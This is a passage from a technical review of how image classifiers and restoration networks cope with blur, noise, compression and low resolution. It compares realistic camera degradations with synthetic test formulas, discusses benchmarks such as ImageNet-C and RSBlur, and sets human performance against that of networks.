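The usual source of real examples is the Smartphone Image Denoising Dataset (SIDD), which pairs noisy phone photographs with clean versions of the same scene. According to *NTIRE 2020 Challenge on Real Image Denoising* (2020), it covers ten scenes, five phones and sensitivity settings from ISO 50 to 10,000. In *Parametric Gaussian Noise Mixer (PGNM)*, Song and Rodríguez Muñoz (2026) fitted a statistical model to this noise, then removed one feature at a time. When they made each pixel's noise independent of its neighbours, the error in the correlation between nearby pixels rose by 586%, and the error in the correlation between different colours at nearby pixels rose by 770%. These percentages are so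 large partly because the full model fitted so well. The typical error in a correlation between nearby pixels rose from about 0.009 to 0.064. Most of the dependence between pixels was confined to a square of 5 × 5 pixels.

The Gaussian distribution also had the wrong shape, since real phone noise was lopsided and had more extreme values. When Song and Rodríguez Muñoz replaced the measured distribution at each brightness with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance, both of their measures of mismatch more than doubled.

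*FSID* (2022) describes the phones used for SIDD, which include the iPhone 7 and the Galaxy S6 Edge, as relatively old. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024) point out in *sRGB Real Noise Modeling via Noise-Aware Sampling with Normalizing Flows* that SIDD's finished images come from a simplified processing pipeline, so their noise may differ from the noise in images a phone saves. Noise in images from recent phones that merge several exposures and denoise heavily could be further from the Gaussian formula than the noise in SIDD is.

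Correlation between the noise in neighboring pixels matters most for a vision model when software shrinks the picture. Averaging 4 × 4 blocks cuts independent noise to a quarter. If the noise were identical within each 2 × 2 group, each block would contain four independent values instead of sixteen, and averaging would only halve the noise. Real noise lies somewhere between these cases, so a test that adds independent noise to a full-size photograph can understate how much noise reaches the model.

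### Blur with a shape

A Gaussian kernel fades smoothly and equally in all directions. Missed focus produces something closer to an evenly lit disc, the image of the lens opening. Camera shake smears each point along a path that is often curved and uneven. Faults in the lens, called aberrations, produce other shapes. Coma gives each point a comet-like tail, astigmatism stretches it in one direction and trefoil gives it three lobes. Many aberrations also differ between colours and get worse towards the edge of the frame.

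Blur kernels of the same overall width can affect fine detail very differently. The table compares a Gaussian kernel of σ = 2 pixels with two kernels of almost the same spread, one for a disc and one for straight, steady movement.

| Kernel | Contrast kept at 0.05 cycles per pixel | Contrast kept at 0.25 cycles per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 2 | 82% | 0.7% |
| Disc, radius 4 | 82% | 7%, light and dark swapped |
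| Movement over 7 pixels, across the stripes | 81% | 14%, light and dark swapped |
| Movement over 7 pixels, along the stripes | 100% | 100% |

All rows except the last give similar values for coarse detail. At 0.25 cycles per pixel, the disc leaves about ten times as much contrast as the Gaussian, but it swaps the light and dark stripes. A model that copes with Gaussian blur by ignoring fine detail would then have to cope with fine detail that is still visible but reversed. Movement doesn't blur detail that runs parallel to it.

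Even if a lens's blur were perfectly Gaussian, the picture would differ from the test formula's, because the lens blurs light before the tone curve is applied and the formula blurs pixel values afterwards. In the chalkboard example, applying the σ = 1 kernel to the finished file gives the one-pixel chalk stroke a value of 0.42. If the same kernel acts on the light, the sensor receives 0.403 × 0.787 + 0.597 × 0.010 = 0.32, which the tone curve turns into 0.60, so the stroke would stay much more visible in a real photo.

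Saturation makes a bigger difference. A lamp one pixel wide on a black background might send ten times as much light as the sensor can record. If the lens blurs it, the central three pixels each receive more than the maximum, so the photograph shows a white spot three pixels wide. Blurring a sharp image in which the lamp is already clipped to 1 gives a grey spot with a peak of 0.40.

### What RSBlur measured

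Rim and colleagues built a camera system to find out how much such differences matter. A beam splitter sent the light from one lens to two sensors. One sensor took a single blurred photograph over a tenth of a second, while the other took nine sharp ones in the same time. The researchers averaged the nine to make a synthetic version of the same blur. The resulting dataset, RSBlur, has 13,358 real blurred images of 697 outdoor scenes.

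They named four causes of the gap between the two kinds of blur:

- The sharp frames have pauses between them, so the synthetic streaks are broken. Zhong, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Blur Interpolation Transformer for Real-World Motion from Blur*, describe the same fault as unnatural spikes or steps.
- Saturated pixels leave distinctive patterns that averaging does not reproduce.
- Averaging many frames removes noise that a real blurred photograph has.
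- Camera processing distorts both the blur and the noise.

To compare the effects of these causes, they trained the same deblurring network on different versions of the synthetic images and tested it on 3,360 real blurred photographs. They scored the restored images by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is $10\log_{10}(1/\text{mean squared error})$ for pixel values from 0 to 1. A gain of 3 decibels (dB) means roughly half the mean squared error.

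| Training images | PSNR on real blur |
|---|---|
| Nine frames averaged as finished values | 30.12 dB |
| Nine frames averaged as light | 30.90 dB |
| Averaged as light, with gaps filled by interpolation | 30.20 dB |
| The same plus Gaussian noise | 31.77 dB |
| The same plus Gaussian noise and simulated saturation | 31.83 dB |
| Interpolation, saturation, Poisson-Gaussian noise and camera processing | 32.06 dB |
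| Real blurred photographs | 32.53 dB |

The full simulation closed about four fifths of the gap between the crudest synthetic blur and real blur. Filling the pauses between frames initially made results worse, because interpolation expanded nine frames to 65 and averaging that many removed almost all the noise. Adding plain Gaussian noise then gained 1.57 dB, by far the largest step in the table. Replacing it with realistic noise and camera processing gained only another 0.23 dB. For this purpose, getting the noise strength roughly right mattered more than getting the type right, which favours the simple formula.

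Training data that is realistic for one camera can give worse results on another. A network trained on real photographs from a Sony camera scored 29.67 dB on a second camera's blur, while one trained on synthetic blur with Gaussian noise and saturation scored 31.41. When Rim and colleagues simulated the Sony's noise and processing, the score on Sony photographs rose from 29.95 to 30.32, but the score on the second camera fell from 31.41 to 30.48.

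*Towards Real-World Video Deblurring by Exploring Blur Formation Process* (Cao, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) reports gains of more than 5 dB from forming the blur in raw sensor data and matching the camera's processing. All these figures concern restoration, where every pixel affects the score. A classifier only has to name the object, so a difference that lowers a deblurring network's score by 2 dB might not change any labels.

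### Rescaling, and why small is not the same as far away

When an app shrinks a photograph, it applies a rescaling formula itself, so the formula used in a test doesn't have to approximate a camera process. The result still depends on whether the program widens its kernel to match the amount of reduction.

Parmar and colleagues measured the effect with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images by the statistics of their features inside an image classifier. Identical sets score 0. They reduced the same face photographs from 1,024 to 299 pixels with several programs and compared each result with Pillow's bicubic version. Pillow's bilinear version scored 0.64, PyTorch's bilinear version 4.36 and nearest-neighbour 7.43. Faces generated by StyleGAN2, a strong image generator, scored about 3 against real ones, so by this measure the last two versions differed more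 from Pillow's bicubic version than artificial faces did from real ones. The choice of resizing software could also change which generator, or which stage of its training, scored best.

These results concern the scoring of image generators and the libraries' default settings at the time. They don't measure how many of a classifier's answers would change, though the difference evidently affects the classifier used to compute FID.

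Testers also shrink images to imitate distance, but a shrunken face has much less blur and noise than one photographed from farther away. Suppose a face is 200 pixels wide in a photograph with a lens blur of σ = 1 pixel and independent noise of 0.02. Shrinking the photograph fourfold by area averaging makes the face 50 pixels wide, but it also reduces the blur to 0.25 pixels and the noise to 0.005. If the photographer instead stands four times as far away, the face is again 50 pixels wide, but the blur is still about 1 pixel and the noise is still 0.02.

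Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023), in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, note that a car camera's lens blurs everything beyond a few metres by about the same amount, so blur does more harm to distant objects, which appear smaller in the image. A pedestrian only tens of pixels tall can be severely blurred in a picture that looks sharp overall. Compression also does more harm to distant objects, since a distant face covers fewer 8 × 8 pixel blocks.

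### Whether realism changes conclusions about models

A more faithful simulation is only worthwhile if it leads to different conclusions, and whether it does depends on the conclusion. Kamann and Rother tested models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, person, car and so on. They scored the models by mean intersection over union, which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover, averaged over the categories. They used optical design software to compute realistic lens blur, which grew towards the edge of the image.

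Kamann and Rother's best version of one widely used model scored 78.6% on clean images, 76.4% with the lens blur and 60.4% with ImageNet-C's Gaussian blur. It scored 50.2% with their brightness-dependent noise and 14.9% with Gaussian noise. Predictions based on the Gaussian scores would have greatly overestimated the damage from the lens blur and the brightness-dependent noise. However, Kamann and Rother did not match the strengths, so the gaps may reflect the amount of blur and noise more than the type.

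The rankings matched more closely. Of the 66 pairs among the twelve models, Gaussian blur put 53 in the same order as lens blur did. Scores on clean images predicted the lens blur ranking better, putting 61 pairs in the same order, because the lens blur was so mild that a model's ordinary ability mostly decided its rank. Gaussian noise and brightness-dependent noise also put 53 pairs in the same order as each other.

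OpticsBench, a benchmark by Müller and colleagues, blurs ImageNet photographs with coma, astigmatism, trefoil and a mixture of defocus and spherical aberration. They matched the strength of each blur to that of ImageNet-C's defocus disc by adjusting the kernel until it had a similar effect on sharpness. The ranking of 70 networks under these aberrations agreed only weakly with their ranking under the disc. The average Kendall's τ was 0.276, which means that about 64% of pairs of networks kept their order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

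This is the clearest sign that a blur's shape can matter even when its size stays the same, though the comparison is with a disc, not a Gaussian. Some of the reversals may involve networks with nearly equal accuracy. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the kernels were larger than real lenses would usually produce over a whole image. Real lenses also mix several aberrations. The severity of aberrations seems to matter in restoration as well. *Towards Blind Lens Aberration Correction via Large LensLib Pre-training* (2025) found that a general restoration model trained without lens data handled the mild aberrations of high-end lenses but performed poorly on stronger ones.

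The simple formulas also ignore depth. When a camera focuses on a nearby cup, the wall behind it blurs but the cup stays sharp. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, imitate this by estimating the distance of each part of a photograph, dividing the scene into layers and blurring each layer by its distance from the point of focus. To check the method, they made 200 similar images with Adobe After Effects, which is professional effects software, and ran a model that estimates the orientation of surfaces on both versions. Its errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.80, clearly higher than with ImageNet-C's uniform defocus. Because After Effects is itself a simulation, this shows agreement with a more careful imitation, not with a camera.

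On ImageNet, Kar and colleagues compared models by mean corruption error. This is a model's error on corrupted images divided by that of AlexNet, an older network, and averaged over corruption types. The models ranked similarly on the flat and depth-aware corruptions, except for some that used special training methods. ANT trains on deliberately difficult noise, and AugMix trains on mixtures of altered images. ANT did better than AugMix on the flat corruptions but equalled it on the depth-aware ones. Adding another method, DeepAugment, to AugMix also helped much more on the flat corruptions than on the depth-aware ones.

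Training experiments with the realistic kernels support the same conclusion. Müller and colleagues trained the network DenseNet161 on lens aberrations and tested it on a 100-category version of ImageNet. At middle severity, its accuracy rose by 28 to 30 percentage points on the aberrations it had trained on, but by only about 18 points on the defocus disc and Gaussian blur, which it had not trained on. Kar and colleagues found that training on ImageNet-C's corruptions lowered their surface model's error on the After Effects images from 7.84 to 6.50, and that adding depth-aware corruptions lowered it to 4.94.

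## Controlled tests on image classifiers and on people

Most tests of blur, noise and resolution don't try to imitate real cameras. A tester takes a labelled photograph, applies a known amount of one corruption, runs the model on both versions and repeats this with other amounts. Both versions show the same object from the same angle, so if the model names the object correctly in the original but not in the corrupted version, the corruption caused the mistake. Found photographs seldom allow that conclusion, because the blurred ones tend to differ in content from the sharp ones (they may show running children or dim rooms, for example). *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics* (2025) makes a related distinction between an image's quality, which depends on the imaging conditions, and its difficulty, which also depends on content and composition. A controlled test changes the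 quality while keeping the content the same. Plotting the results at different strengths gives a curve of accuracy against the amount of corruption.

### The first accuracy curves

Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, ran what they describe as the first large-scale test of this kind on natural images. They tested four networks (a version of AlexNet, VGG-CNN-S, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) on ten photographs from each of ImageNet's thousand categories. They applied Gaussian blur from σ = 1 to σ = 9 pixels and Gaussian noise from 0.04 to 0.39. They also tested reduced contrast and two kinds of compression.

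All four networks lost a lot of accuracy at moderate blur. In one example, a blur of σ = 2 changed VGG-16's label from "Persian cat" to "toy poodle". At a noise level of 0.35, average accuracy was below 20%, although Dodge and Karam judged that people could still recognise the images easily. JPEG compression had little effect on accuracy until the quality setting fell below 10 out of 100. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, the two deeper networks, lost accuracy more slowly under noise than the other two.

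Dodge and Karam looked at VGG-16's internal responses to the cat photograph to see where the damage arose. Blur hardly changed the first layer's responses but changed the last layer's considerably. Noise activated many first-layer filters. This is only one photograph, but the result fits the mathematics, because noise adds fine detail for the early filters to respond to, whereas blur only removes detail.

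These networks are long out of date, and their scores now matter only as history. Later researchers kept the form of the test.

### People and networks on the same images

If people also fail on a badly blurred photograph, a network's failure may only mean that the blur has removed the information needed to recognize the image. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, therefore tested 15 people recruited online and three networks on telling ten breeds of dog apart. The people first studied 25 clean photographs of each breed, and could look at them again while answering. Blur ranged from σ = 2 to 10 pixels. Noise ranged from 0.16 up to 0.78, because people had still done well at 0.39 in a trial run.

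People classified 92.9% of clean photographs correctly, excluding one participant who scored 8%, and the networks did about as well. On distorted images, people did much better than the networks, even those trained on the same kind of distortion. Blur lowered people's accuracy faster than noise did, but the networks' accuracy fell faster with noise. A tester who chose levels of blur and noise that looked equally hard would therefore have picked noise that was far harder for those networks than the blur.

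The procedure may have exaggerated people's lead. Each image appeared first at its strongest distortion and came back in a milder version only after a wrong answer. A correct answer also counted for all the milder levels. Random guessing would therefore score 10% at the strongest level and $1-0.9^5=41\%$ at the weakest. The networks went through the same steps, but at high distortion the ones without special training assigned most images to one or two breeds. A network that keeps giving the same answer gains nothing from extra attempts. Scores at the strongest level don't have this problem because they come from a single attempt.

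*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) reports a more tightly controlled comparison, with 82,880 answers collected in a laboratory from five or six people in most of the twelve experiments. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise to limit feedback processing in the brain, because the networks had no feedback connections. People and networks chose among 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, so people did not need to know a hundred breeds of dog.

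People were more accurate than ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet on every distortion except minor changes of colour. The margin was small for low contrast and larger for Gaussian blur and noise. To test noise, the researchers turned each picture grey, cut its contrast to 30%, and then added uniform noise, in which every value within a fixed range is equally likely. Cutting the contrast makes any given noise about 3.3 times as strong relative to the picture, so these noise levels can't be compared directly with Dodge and Karam's.

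As the noise increased, people still spread their answers fairly evenly over the 16 categories, while ResNet-152 came to answer "bottle" for almost every image. An earlier paper from the same line of work, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), suggests that networks may treat noise as part of the object's texture, whereas people see it as a layer in front of the picture.

Contrary to Dodge and Karam, Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained from scratch on a distortion beat people on that same distortion. The amount of training probably explains much of the difference, since Dodge and Karam had only 25 training photographs per breed and Geirhos and colleagues used about a fifth of ImageNet. In both studies, people did better on blur and noise than networks that had not been trained on those distortions.

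Reliance on texture may also help explain why blur does so much harm. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, used pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as an aeroplane with the skin of an elephant. Adults go by shape about 96% of the time, and networks typically only 20% to 40%. Blur removes fine texture before it removes outlines, so a model that depends on texture should suffer more. Lu and colleagues also trained networks on images that began blurred, pale and low in contrast and gradually became clearer, roughly as an infant's vision does. One of these networks chose shape 90% of the time, and the method made networks more resistant to corruptions.

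The newest human comparison reanalyses data from the same kind of laboratory task. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, object to measuring severity by a software setting or by the errors of a reference model, and use people's accuracy as the scale instead. They first convert each accuracy $p$ to $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. For each distortion setting they then compute

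$$\Delta=\frac{\bar l_{\text{distorted}}-\bar l_{\text{clean}}}{s_{\text{clean}}},$$

where the bars are averages over people and $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the spread among people on clean images. A Δ of −3 means that the distortion moved people's results by three times that spread. Blur and contrast settings with the same Δ are equally hard for people, however different they look.

Models were usually more accurate than people on images that people found as easy as clean ones, but people were often more accurate under strong blur. People also agreed with one another about which images were hard more than they agreed with any model. For convolutional networks such as ResNet, agreement with people fell almost to zero under strong blur and strong uniform noise. Models trained on images and text together, such as CLIP, agreed with people most across mild and strong distortions, but still much less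 than people agreed with one another. A person therefore can't reliably tell which blurred photographs a model will get wrong.

Xu and colleagues tested only four people at each setting, so small differences between settings are uncertain. But at 11 of the 65 distortion settings, people's accuracy was not clearly above chance. This matters for test design because the label describes the original photograph, and the distorted image that the model receives may contain no evidence for it.

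### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

By 2018 each group was using its own corruptions and strengths, which made results hard to compare. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* fixed a common set. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs at five severities each:

- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse (random black, white or coloured dots).
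- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Gaussian blur is not one of the fifteen corruptions averaged in an ImageNet-C score. It belongs to an extra set of four that developers may use while adjusting their models, so that they don't tune them to the main test. Gaussian noise and pixelation, the only form of rescaling in the main test, each count for one fifteenth of the score.

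Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is the share of wrong answers on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The average over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage, is the mean corruption error, or mCE. A model can have a low mCE just because it makes few errors on any image, so a second score first subtracts the errors on clean photographs:

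$$\text{Relative CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s}\big(E_{s,c}-E_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}.$$

Take ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015, on Gaussian noise. AlexNet's error averages 88.6% over the five severities and ResNet-50's corruption error is 80, so ResNet-50 is wrong about 0.80 × 88.6 = 70.9% of the time. On clean photographs the two networks are wrong 43.5% and 23.9% of the time. Noise therefore costs AlexNet 45.1 percentage points and ResNet-50 47.0, and the relative score is 47.0/45.1, or 104. The other rows work in the same way:

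| Corruption | AlexNet error | ResNet-50 error | CE | Relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 70.9% | 80 | 104 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0% | 61.5% | 75 | 97 |
| Pixelation | 71.8% | 55.3% | 77 | 111 |
| All 15 | | | 76.7 | 105.0 |

Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, error on clean images nearly halved and mCE fell from 100 to 76.7, but the relative score rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed and that ResNet-50 did better on corrupted images mostly because it did better on all images.

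That conclusion depends on counting the loss in percentage points, and AlexNet had less accuracy to lose. Under Gaussian noise, AlexNet kept 11.4 of its 56.5 points, or 20%, while ResNet-50 kept 29.1 of 76.1, or 38%. Measured by the share of accuracy kept, ResNet-50 was nearly twice as robust. The relative score is also sensitive where AlexNet lost little accuracy. Under JPEG compression, AlexNet lost only 17 points and ResNet-50 lost about 23, which gives ResNet-50 a relative score of 132 and raises its average. Some other networks of the period improved on both mCE and relative mCE. The large ResNeXt-101 had a clean error of 21.0%, an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1.

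Using AlexNet as the reference is a convention, and any other reference gives different numbers. Saxena and colleagues compute mCE for vision-language models against Gemma-3-12B on one set of questions and Molmo2-8B on another. On the harder set, where the reference answers only 31% of clean questions correctly, every model's mCE falls between 85 and 102. mCE scores from that benchmark therefore can't be compared with scores from ImageNet-C.

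*Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) argues that a benchmark's estimate of robustness varies a lot with the corruptions it includes. The paper calls two corruptions overlapping when models that resist one tend to resist the other. If Gaussian and shot noise overlap heavily, for instance, adding shot noise to a test that already includes Gaussian noise provides little new information, but shot noise still counts for a fifteenth of the mCE.

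An mCE also doesn't show how many mistakes a model will make in use. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average over corruptions, weighted by roughly how often each occurs in the world, but the benchmark has no data on those frequencies and weights its 15 types equally. Suppose that 2% of the photographs ResNet-50 receives are as noisy as the benchmark's, and the rest are clean. Its overall error is then 0.98 × 23.9 + 0.02 × 70.9 = 24.8%, compared with 23.9% on clean photographs alone. If the noisy share is 30%, the overall error is 38.0%. A controlled test can measure the 70.9% error on noisy photographs, but only a survey of real photographs can determine how common the noisy ones are.

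### One corruption, two versions

Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files, but researchers can also use the published code to apply each corruption in memory, just before the image reaches the model. Ford and colleagues tested one noise-trained network both ways on the strongest Gaussian noise, and because of the compression it scored 57% in memory but 10% on the files. In one example, the network classified an image corrupted in memory as a space shuttle with 99% confidence and the compressed copy as a submarine with 52% confidence.

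Averaged over all five severities of Gaussian noise, the accuracies were:

| | In memory | JPEG files |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Inception v3 | 40.3% | 36.6% |
| Noise-trained Inception v3 | 67.5% | 40.3% |

Researchers could report that noise training gained 27 points or only 4, depending on which version of the test they used. Ford and colleagues attribute the difference to compression artefacts. But the ordinary network also scored nine points lower on the JPEG files for defocus blur, where there is less fine detail for compression to discard, so the two versions may differ in some other way as well. The files are arguably closer to real photographs, since phones usually save pictures as JPEGs with the noise already in them. Robustness scores from the two versions shouldn't be compared with each other.

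### Newer models on ImageNet-C

ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 dates from 2019, and the strongest encoders now far outperform that generation on most image tests. *DINOv3* (2025) introduced an encoder trained on images without labels. With a simple classifier trained on top, the encoder had the best ImageNet-C result of the models compared, although another encoder did slightly better on some sets of deliberately difficult photographs.

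Other widely used models still do badly. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP's accuracy averaged 25.7% over the 15 corruptions. CLIP scored 13.0% on Gaussian noise, 24.1% on defocus blur and 33.0% on pixelation, compared with 55.0% on changed brightness. Noise was its worst category, as it had been for AlexNet. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how far ordinary edits such as compression and brightness changes shift the vectors produced by six large encoders from OpenAI and Meta. They found that the encoders were generally not robust, and that their measures of this shift could predict the effect on tasks such as classification.

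*Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) counted errors per category at the highest severity. ResNet-50 made 43.8 errors under defocus blur and 42.0 under Gaussian noise, while ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, made 30.4 and 24.1. If the test used all 50 of ImageNet's validation photographs in each category, ResNet-50 was wrong on 88% of the blurred images and 84% of the noisy ones, and the transformer on 61% and 48%. Newer designs have lowered the error considerably, and more for noise than for blur.

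Researchers disagree about whether the highest severity is a fair test. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves it out because the distortion often hides the object. Leaving it out may be too cautious for Gaussian noise. ImageNet-C's strongest Gaussian noise is 0.38, and people in Dodge and Karam's trial run could still tell dog breeds apart at 0.39. But they had only ten breeds to choose from, and neither study tested people on the ImageNet-C files.

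### Scale and resolution

ImageNet-C says little about size, but its companion ImageNet-P does. For each photograph it has short sequences of more than 30 frames, in which every frame differs slightly from the one before. In the scale sequences the object gradually changes size. The score is the flip probability, the share of steps at which the model changes its answer. If the model changes its answer $k_i$ times in sequence $i$, then for $m$ sequences of $n$ frames

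$$\mathrm{FP}=\frac{k_1+k_2+\dots+k_m}{m(n-1)},$$

because each sequence has $n-1$ steps. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changed its answer at 15.6% of the steps. Over 30 steps, that is between four and five changes of mind about one object. AlexNet did so at 23.5% of the steps and ResNet-50 at about 11%. Flip probability measures consistency, so a model that gave the same wrong answer throughout would get a perfect score.

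Part of this sensitivity comes from the way networks learn. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, point out that training software usually picks a random region of each photograph and resizes it to the network's input size, whereas testing uses a large central region. If the training region's side is a fraction $q$ of the photograph's, then

$$\frac{\text{object's size in testing}}{\text{object's size in training}}\approx 1.15\,q.$$

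With the usual settings, $q$ lies between 0.28 and 1, and the ratio averages about 0.80. The network has mostly learned from objects that look larger than the ones in the test, and a larger test image makes up for this. A ResNet-50 trained at 224 × 224 pixels got 77.0% right at that size and 78.4% at 288 × 288, but only 76.6% at 448 × 448.

Low resolution can therefore hurt a model by removing detail and by making objects cover fewer pixels than they did in the network's training images. Tests differ in which of these effects they measure. Touvron and colleagues gave their network the small image as it was. Pathak, Marjit and colleagues (2025), in *LR0.FM*, shrank photographs with bicubic interpolation and then enlarged them to the model's normal input size, so the objects kept their size and lost only detail. They tested 66 versions of ten vision-language models, including CLIP and SigLIP,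 on 15 datasets. The models had not been trained on the datasets' labels. Each model compared the image with phrases such as "a photo of a" followed by each label, and the best match counted as its answer.

| Pixels per side | ResNet-50, small image as it is (Touvron and colleagues) | EVA-B/16, small image enlarged (Pathak and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 224 | 77.0% | 69.6% |
| 128 | 65.4% | 68.8% |
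| 64 | 29.4% | 65.2% |
| 32 | | 53.5% |
| 16 | | 28.1% |

The comparison is rough because the columns come from different models and different photographs (ImageNet on the left, an average of 15 datasets on the right). But at 64 pixels ResNet-50 had lost 48 points and EVA-B/16 only 4, and lost detail alone is unlikely to explain that difference. Touvron and colleagues found a more specific cause in how ResNet-50 averages its last features, over a 7 × 7 grid at 224 pixels but only a 2 × 2 grid at 64. The share of averages equal to zero rose from 0.5% to 29.8%, so the final layer received values outside the range it had trained on. When the researchers retrained only the last layers at the test size, a ResNet-50 trained on 128-pixel images reached 77.1%, about the same as the ordinary network at 224. Tests that feed small images straight into a fixed-size network therefore measure this mismatch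 as well as the loss of detail.

In Pathak and colleagues' tests, larger models were generally more robust to low resolution. The quality of the training data mattered more than its quantity. Models built for larger inputs, such as 336 × 336 pixels, did worse than their 224-pixel counterparts, probably because the software had to stretch a 16-pixel image even further. Many of the mistakes were near misses, such as a vulture for a bald eagle. Low resolution changed the early layers of EVA-B/16 more than the late ones, whereas blur hardly changed the first layer of Dodge and Karam's VGG-16. The two studies used very different networks and measures, so the results may not conflict.

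Pathak and colleagues also found that a common score, the accuracy at low resolution divided by the accuracy at full resolution, can be high for a model that does poorly at both. One version of the ALBEF model identified aircraft types with 2.7% accuracy at full resolution and 1% at 16 pixels, which is what guessing would give. Its score of 37% was among the highest on that dataset. They corrected the score so that it falls to zero for models whose accuracy at full resolution is already close to guessing.

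Averaging over datasets causes a different problem, because it can hide how much model rankings vary between them. At 16 pixels, the overall ranking of the 66 models had a rank correlation of 0.99 with their ranking on ImageNet, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Its correlation with their ranking on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, was 0.26. Choosing a model for blurry satellite pictures by its low-resolution ImageNet score would be not much better than choosing at random, even though the corruption was the same in both tests.

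## Experiments that train models on degraded images

Developers who add artificially blurred or noisy images to a training set assume that this will also help the model with real degradation. Cameras don't follow the synthetic formulas exactly, so the assumption can hold only if training on one kind of degradation also helps with somewhat different kinds. Researchers can check this without collecting degraded photographs by training a network on one synthetic corruption and testing it on another. If training on one simulated blur doesn't help with a second, it is unlikely to help with the blur from a shaking hand.

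### From one blur to another

In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) took a VGG-16 network trained on sharp ImageNet photographs and trained it for three more passes through the data, using a mixture of sharp and blurred pictures. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the correct label is among the network's five best guesses.

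| Test images | No extra training | Trained on sharp and defocused images | Trained on sharp images and camera shake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9% | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| Defocus disc, radius 8 | 61.0% | 87.0% | 82.4% |
| Simulated camera shake | 69.0% | 80.8% | 88.8% |
| Horizontal movement, 8 pixels | 83.3% | 80.7% | 88.5% |

In this study, training on one blur often helped with others, although later papers sometimes cite it as evidence that it doesn't. Training on camera shake improved results on defocus about four fifths as much as training on defocus itself did, and training on defocus gave about three fifths of the possible improvement on camera shake. But training on defocus made the network almost three points worse on horizontal movement. Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest that this is because a disc weakens fine detail equally in all directions, whereas straight movement weakens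 it in only one. The simulated shake followed random curved paths, so it covered many directions, which may be why training on it helped with both other blurs.

The sharp pictures in the mixture were essential. A network trained only on the radius-8 disc was right on 88.4% of images blurred that way and 16.1% of sharp photographs.

### Why noise training looked narrow, then broad

For noise, the early results were much worse. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks from scratch on one distortion at a time and tested them on the rest. A network trained on uniform noise did little better than chance on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, although people find the two rather similar. Networks trained on eight distortions at once did well on all eight, but got only 11% to 14% right on the one kind of noise left out of their training. Chance was about 6%, and a network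 trained on that noise got more than 70%.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on various ImageNet-C corruptions. With some exceptions, each network became robust only to the corruptions it was trained on. A few also became more accurate on YTBB-Robust, a set of real video frames, with gains of 4.0 points after training on Gaussian noise, 2.0 after pixelation and 6.3 after JPEG compression. The improvements weren't consistent across other natural test sets.

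Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They continued training an ordinary ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise added to half of each batch. They also tuned the noise strength and found that σ = 0.5 worked best. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. It also rose, from 42.3% to 47.1%, when the three noise corruptions were excluded. Accuracy on clean photographs hardly changed.

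The experiments differed in several ways at once:

| | Starting point | Noise in training | Clean images in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues | from scratch | uniform, eight strengths | only at the zero-noise setting, in grey and at low contrast |
| Taori and colleagues | from scratch | ImageNet-C's own corruptions and severities | not a fixed half |
| Ford and colleagues | from scratch | Gaussian, σ anywhere from 0 to 0.4 | not a fixed half |
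| Rusak and colleagues | trained network | Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | half |

Rusak and colleagues point out that Geirhos and colleagues used far stronger noise, but this is true only of the top settings. Uniform noise between −0.9 and 0.9 has a standard deviation of 0.52, and the pictures had only 30% of their normal contrast, so it was like adding noise with σ = 1.7 to a normal-contrast picture (before clipping). By the same calculation, five of the eight settings were weaker than σ = 0.5, so noise strength is probably not the whole explanation.

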